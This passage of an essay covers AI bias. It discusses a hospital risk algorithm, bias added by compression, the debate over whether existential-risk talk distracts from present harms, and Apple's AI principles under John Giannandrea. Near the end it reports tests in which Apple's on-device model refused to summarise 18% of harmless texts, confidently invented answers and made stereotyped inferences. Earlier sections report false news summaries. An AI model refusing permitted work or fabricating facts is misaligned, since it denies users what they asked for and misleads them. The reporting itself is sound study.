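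Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The program gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra care, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with medical records and found that, at the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

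The program's developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. It predicted cost about equally well for black and white patients. But black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the program underestimated how much care they needed.

When the researchers reported the bias to the manufacturer, it confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together, they replaced the target with one that combined predicted cost and predicted chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure.

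Whether this counts as biased data depends on how broadly one uses the term. The cost figures were accurate, so checking them for errors would have found nothing. The mistake was choosing to predict cost. Giannandrea could reasonably reply that the prediction target is part of the training data, and that in 2016 he had talked about the data "that we choose". On that reading the case supports him, and a later study suggests that data checks can catch such mistakes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on 1,024 patients, half black and half white, who made up 3% of a health-claims dataset. The researchers compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets, and report that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased one.

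The case supports Giannandrea's call for openness more clearly. Most companies keep such algorithms secret, and outsiders can usually show a disparity but not explain it. Obermeyer's team found the cause because they had the program's inputs and objective as well as its scores.

### Bias from the model itself

Hooker argues that developers' ordinary engineering decisions add to the bias a model gets from its data, though they make most of those decisions for other reasons.

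One of these is compression, in which engineers remove some of a large model's connections or store its numbers less precisely so that it can run on a phone or other cheap hardware. Overall accuracy can stay almost the same while errors rise sharply on a small set of unusual examples. Hooker and her colleagues found that compressed models kept their performance on common features but sacrificed it on rare ones, including some linked to gender and age. Privacy techniques can do similar damage. Developers sometimes limit how much a model can learn from any one person's data and add random noise. Researchers Hooker cites found that this reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Stopping training early also hurts the people represented by rare and difficult examples, since models tend to learn those examples late.

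In these cases the data are usually skewed because some groups appear in them less often, and the engineering then makes the result worse. Hooker says that the overall harm is a product of both. Her argument is consistent with Giannandrea's statement that biased data will make a system biased, since he did not claim that good data will make it fair. But it does count against treating data as the whole problem. She worries that people who build models will otherwise regard bias as somebody else's job.

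She also doubts that developers can clean the data thoroughly enough. They would need to know in advance which characteristics matter and have reliable labels for them, but datasets define even race inconsistently, and many people find questions about it intrusive. She suggests compressing the model and comparing it with the original. The examples on which the two disagree tend to be hard and unusual, so a human auditor can check a short list without labelling everything.

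Language models make Giannandrea's remedy harder to carry out. He was thinking mainly of supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples that people have prepared. Nobody could check all of GPT-3's training text, and Hooker notes that word patterns in text datasets often reflect social biases about gender, race and disability. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further to behave as they want. *Bias in the Machine?* cites work by Degelin and colleagues that found fine-tuning can reproduce and intensify bias, so even a developer who knew everything about the original text would have to test the finished model. In medicine, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* traces bias to design as well as training data, and warns that the people using an algorithm are often unaware of the bias.

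### Whether talk of superintelligence crowds out bias

Giannandrea complained that superintelligence had received "way too much airtime", which implies that the attention was going to the wrong problem. Knight agreed, writing that distortions in medical care and criminal justice were "surely a lot more important than killer robots, at least for now".

The argument became much more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 an editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics often add that talk of extinction benefits technology companies. Giannandrea's position fits poorly with that claim, because he was a Google executive who wanted less of this talk.

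*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and questions each. In one version, discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, which draws effort away from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and that the investment increased worry about existential risk rather than the reverse. More investment also does not necessarily mean less work on present harms. But the paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from those harms.

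Part of the argument can be tested directly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three survey experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how serious they would be.

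Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe. The second experiment gave some support to Giannandrea's view, because people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop.

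Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They were looking for messages that would work, so they had little reason to understate the effect of extinction stories. If those stories hold so little of the public's attention, they are unlikely to be drawing much of it away from bias.

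Giannandrea's complaint could still be right about institutions. A survey experiment measures what individuals say after reading a few headlines, and they can rate one danger as more worrying without rating another as less so. Legislatures and research funders, however, must divide limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals while leaving open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible. Testing for distraction in institutions would mean tracking how governments and funders divided their money and staff between bias and extinction risk as talk of extinction grew, and whether work on bias shrank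 or would have grown faster without that talk.

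## Apple's AI organisation and its responsible AI principles

Giannandrea left Google for Apple in April 2018, seven months after his remarks at Disrupt. Apple promptly merged its AI teams into one unit under him, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple promotes AI chief John Giannandrea to its executive team* (2018). That December he joined the executive team as senior vice president of machine learning and AI strategy. Apple put him in charge of AI strategy across all its products, as it announced in *John Giannandrea named to Apple's executive team* (2018). He also oversaw the development of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and Core ML, software that lets developers add machine learning to their apps.

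Giannandrea kept the title for seven years but seems to have lost responsibility for Siri before he left. Bloomberg News reported in March 2025 that Apple had taken Siri away from him, and the company's account of his departure fits that report. *John Giannandrea to retire from Apple* (Apple, 2025) lists his team's work as search and knowledge, machine-learning research, AI infrastructure and foundation models, which are large models that a company trains once and adapts to many tasks. The list does not include Siri, and Tim Cook, the chief executive, credited the new version of Siri to Craig Federighi, the head of software.

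Apple announced on 1 December 2025 that Giannandrea was stepping down and would advise the company until he retired in spring 2026. It then broke up the unit it had assembled for him. Amar Subramanya, who had spent 16 years at Google and then moved to Microsoft, took over foundation models, machine-learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. He reports to Federighi, whereas Giannandrea had reported to Cook. The remaining teams went to Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, and Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services.

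Cook thanked Giannandrea for building up Apple's AI work, but the trade press was less positive. Lee and Chen's *Apple AI chief to retire, replaced by ex-Microsoft executive* mentions a slow start in generative AI, a lukewarm reception for Apple's AI features and repeated delays to Siri. These complaints concern how fast Apple moved and how well its products worked, not whether they treated people fairly, which was the question Giannandrea had prioritised in 2017.

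### The four principles

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in June 2024. The features include rewriting text, summarising notifications and making pictures. They relied largely on two language models, one with about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that runs on the device and a larger one that runs on Apple's servers. In a post about these models, Apple (2024) set out four responsible AI principles.

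"Empower users with intelligent tools" means finding specific needs that AI can responsibly meet, and respecting how people choose to use the tools. Under "Represent our users", Apple promises to work continuously "to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases". Under "Design with care", it commits to looking for possible misuse and harm at every stage from design to evaluation. "Protect privacy" covers on-device processing and a promise not to train the foundation models on users' private data or their interactions with Apple's products.

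Apple has barely changed the wording since. In 2025 it added a promise to monitor its tools as well as improve them. It kept all four principles in 2026, when it introduced a third generation of models, built with Google. The principles are company policy, and Apple does not attribute them to Giannandrea, so they are poor evidence of his own views on AI risk.

### How Apple applies them

Apple trained the first models on text from licensed publications, public datasets, open-source code and web pages collected by its crawler. According to Apple's paper *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), the company filtered the web pages to remove profanity, unsafe material, duplicates, low-quality writing and some kinds of personal information. It also discarded documents that overlapped with any of 811 common benchmarks, so that the models could not score well by having seen the questions.

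These filters would miss most of what Giannandrea meant by hidden bias. An article that always calls the surgeon "he" and the nurse "she" can be well written, polite and free of personal data. The bias lies in the pattern across millions of such pages, and a filter that checks pages one at a time will let them all through.

Apple looks for bias mainly at a later stage, in the models' output. Apple's *Tech Report 2025* describes a list of sensitive content with six categories and 58 subcategories, one of which is "Algorithmic Biases and Stereotypes". Before release, staff and outside evaluators test the models on deliberately risky material, then test each feature separately. Other testers try to provoke harmful output in each language and region, a practice called red teaming. Apple also built datasets to reduce culture-specific stereotypes. Separate guardrail models intercept harmful prompts,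 and a list of overrides catches individual terms, so a slur may trigger a warning in the writing tools.

Testing the output is sensible, since Hooker and others have shown that a model can add bias of its own. But Apple's privacy protections make the testing harder. Many requests never leave the phone, and the rest go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running larger models on servers. The company says this system never stores users' data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. If so, Apple can't check the summaries its models write for real people for patterns. It has to rely on invented or licensed test material and on whatever feedback users choose to send.

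In 2017, Giannandrea asked developers to disclose their training data and search it for hidden bias. Apple has partly done so. It named the kinds of source it used and sometimes the amounts, such as three billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical questions and answers from 20 websites, which it did not identify. The 2026 post has one sentence on sources, listing public information, licensed or purchased data, open datasets, dedicated studies and synthetic data, though Apple promised a fuller technical report that summer. These disclosures give people outside the company too little information to search the data for bias.

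One reason for Apple to withhold data is that it may not be free to republish text it has licensed. Knight also doubted in 2017 that publishing data would explain a complex model. But a company can describe the make-up of its data without releasing it, for example by reporting how often different groups appear and in what roles.

### Catastrophic risk and the White House commitments

None of the four principles mentions catastrophic risk. "Design with care" is broad enough to include it, but the examples Apple gives from its list of sensitive content are hate speech, controversial topics and stereotypes. These priorities are reasonable for a small model that summarises messages, since such a model is not going to automate AI research.

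Apple accepted a wider set of concerns in July 2024, when it joined the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from 15 other AI companies the year before. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) lists eight commitments. Companies agreed to internal and external testing of their models for risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking ability and autonomous control of systems. They also agreed to prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy. Giannandrea had contrasted bias with fears about superintelligence, but the commitments Apple signed while he was its head of AI strategy addressed bias and some of the more extreme dangers together.

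The version of the commitments that the White House issued in September 2023 covered only models more powerful than the best a company had already made, and there was no mechanism for checking compliance. Wang and colleagues therefore checked it themselves by turning the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looking for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

Apple met four of the 30, or 13.3%, the lowest score of the 16 companies. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. Apple was the only company that had not published a list of inappropriate uses for its model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they tested for every danger named in the red-teaming commitment.

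A low score means that Apple had published little, not necessarily that it had done little. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and Apple had signed five months earlier, compared with at least 15 months for the others. But publishing so little fits poorly with Giannandrea's earlier advice to distrust systems whose makers won't explain them.

### The false news summaries

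The best-known failure of Apple Intelligence was a factual error, not bias or a catastrophe. In December 2024, Apple's notification summaries showed some iPhone users a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in a high-profile murder case, had shot himself. The alert attributed the claim to the BBC, which had not reported it. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024).

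The feature also turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, into "Netanyahu arrested". On a Friday in early January, it reported that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The second story was actually about a Brazilian player, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025).

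heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reported that Apple first promised an update that would make clear when its AI had written a summary. A label would have warned readers without making the summaries more accurate. Later in January 2025, Apple switched off the summaries for news apps. It brought them back, with changes, in test versions of iOS 26 that summer, according to Gotechtor's *Apple Quietly Fixed a Feature That Sparked Outrage to Avoid Legal Backlash*.

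Apple acknowledged in its June 2024 post that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance", and it had human graders score 750 of them for each use. It also reported that the summariser did not amplify sensitive content in more than 99% of adversarial tests, but those tests didn't measure whether the summaries were true. Across hundreds of millions of devices, even a very low error rate would produce many false headlines attributed to trusted news organisations.

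The programmer Simon Willison, in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, concluded that nobody should hand headlines to a language model without human review. Apple would find that difficult, because the phone generates the summary privately and no editor sees it. The episode also shows the limits of progress on Giannandrea's favourite test. By 2024 machines could usually restate a text in fewer words, but a small model on a phone still sometimes got the meaning backwards.

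### Independent tests for bias

In February 2026, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, published *On-Device Foundational Biases*, the most direct test of Apple's promise to avoid stereotypes. The researchers wrote a small app that accessed Apple's on-device model through Apple's tools for outside developers, and had the model summarise texts they had designed to expose bias.

The researchers took 200 invented news stories, made four versions of each that differed only in the main character's stated ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* gives the full results. The summaries mentioned ethnicity for 53% of white, 64% of Black, 86% of Hispanic and 89% of Asian characters. Any one summary could be accurate, and the bias shows up only over thousands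 of them, so a person reading their own notifications would be unlikely to notice it.

A second test used more than 70,000 short scenarios about two people with different jobs, such as a surgeon and a nurse, and a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would leave the pronoun ambiguous. Apple's model assigned it to one of the two people 77% of the time, which is an accuracy problem because the model made up a fact. Of those assignments, 67% followed gender stereotypes, which shows bias because random guesses would have matched the stereotype about half the time.

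AI Forensics also wrote 900 ambiguous scenarios involving other characteristics, such as disability, religion and nationality. One described two panellists, one of whom didn't know the topic, and Apple's model identified that person as the one of short stature. The model made unsupported links like this in 15% of the scenarios, and 72% of those links matched a common prejudice. Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of the size, made them in 6% of the scenarios, and 59% matched a common prejudice. Together, these figures mean that Apple's model produced a prejudiced link in about 11% of the scenarios and Google's in about 3.5%. Small size alone therefore can't explain Apple's result.

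AppleInsider considers the ambiguous wording the study's biggest weakness, because real messages may rarely be so unclear. AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are artificial. Apple also adds specially trained components to its model for its own summaries. Outside developers don't get these, so the test is better evidence about other companies' apps that use the model than about Apple's own notifications. Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider carried a response from Apple.

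The cause is uncertain too. The model's guesses about pronouns closely tracked the actual share of women in American occupations, which suggests that it learned them from text describing an unequal world. Compression may also have contributed. Apple stores the on-device model's numbers at two bits each instead of 16. The model's average score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 67.8 to 64.4, but Hooker found that such an average can hide errors on unusual cases. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the uncompressed model and a proper description of its training data, both of which Apple has.

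Apple's larger server model did better in a different test. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) repeated a Bloomberg experiment that found ChatGPT ranked equally qualified job applicants differently depending on the race their names suggested. Apple's model seemed to respond to the content and format of the résumés instead. Given résumés identical except for the names, it declined to choose. When forced to, it always picked the first applicant, which is a bad way to hire people but isn't racial bias. Dittmar and colleagues caution that a model can still discriminate through details that correlate with race, such as where someone went to school.

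In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the on-device model's reliability more generally by asking it 110 questions that contained a false assumption, such as questions about things that don't exist. It confidently made up an answer to 69% of them, compared with 26% for the worst of three similar-sized models from other companies. Apple could fairly object that it had told developers the model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

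Apple did design the model for summarising, and its results there were mixed. Its summaries stuck to the source text 86% of the time, the highest rate of the four models. But it refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, while the others refused none, and Apple's more permissive safety setting made no difference. This excessive caution did not prevent the invented answers.

Pandey and colleagues also found that users would have almost no way of spotting the errors, because the model's wrong answers looked like its right ones and its stated confidence was about 99% for both. Asking each question several times and withholding the answer when the responses disagreed cut confident inventions from 75% to 3% in their test, but it required more computation and left more questions unanswered.
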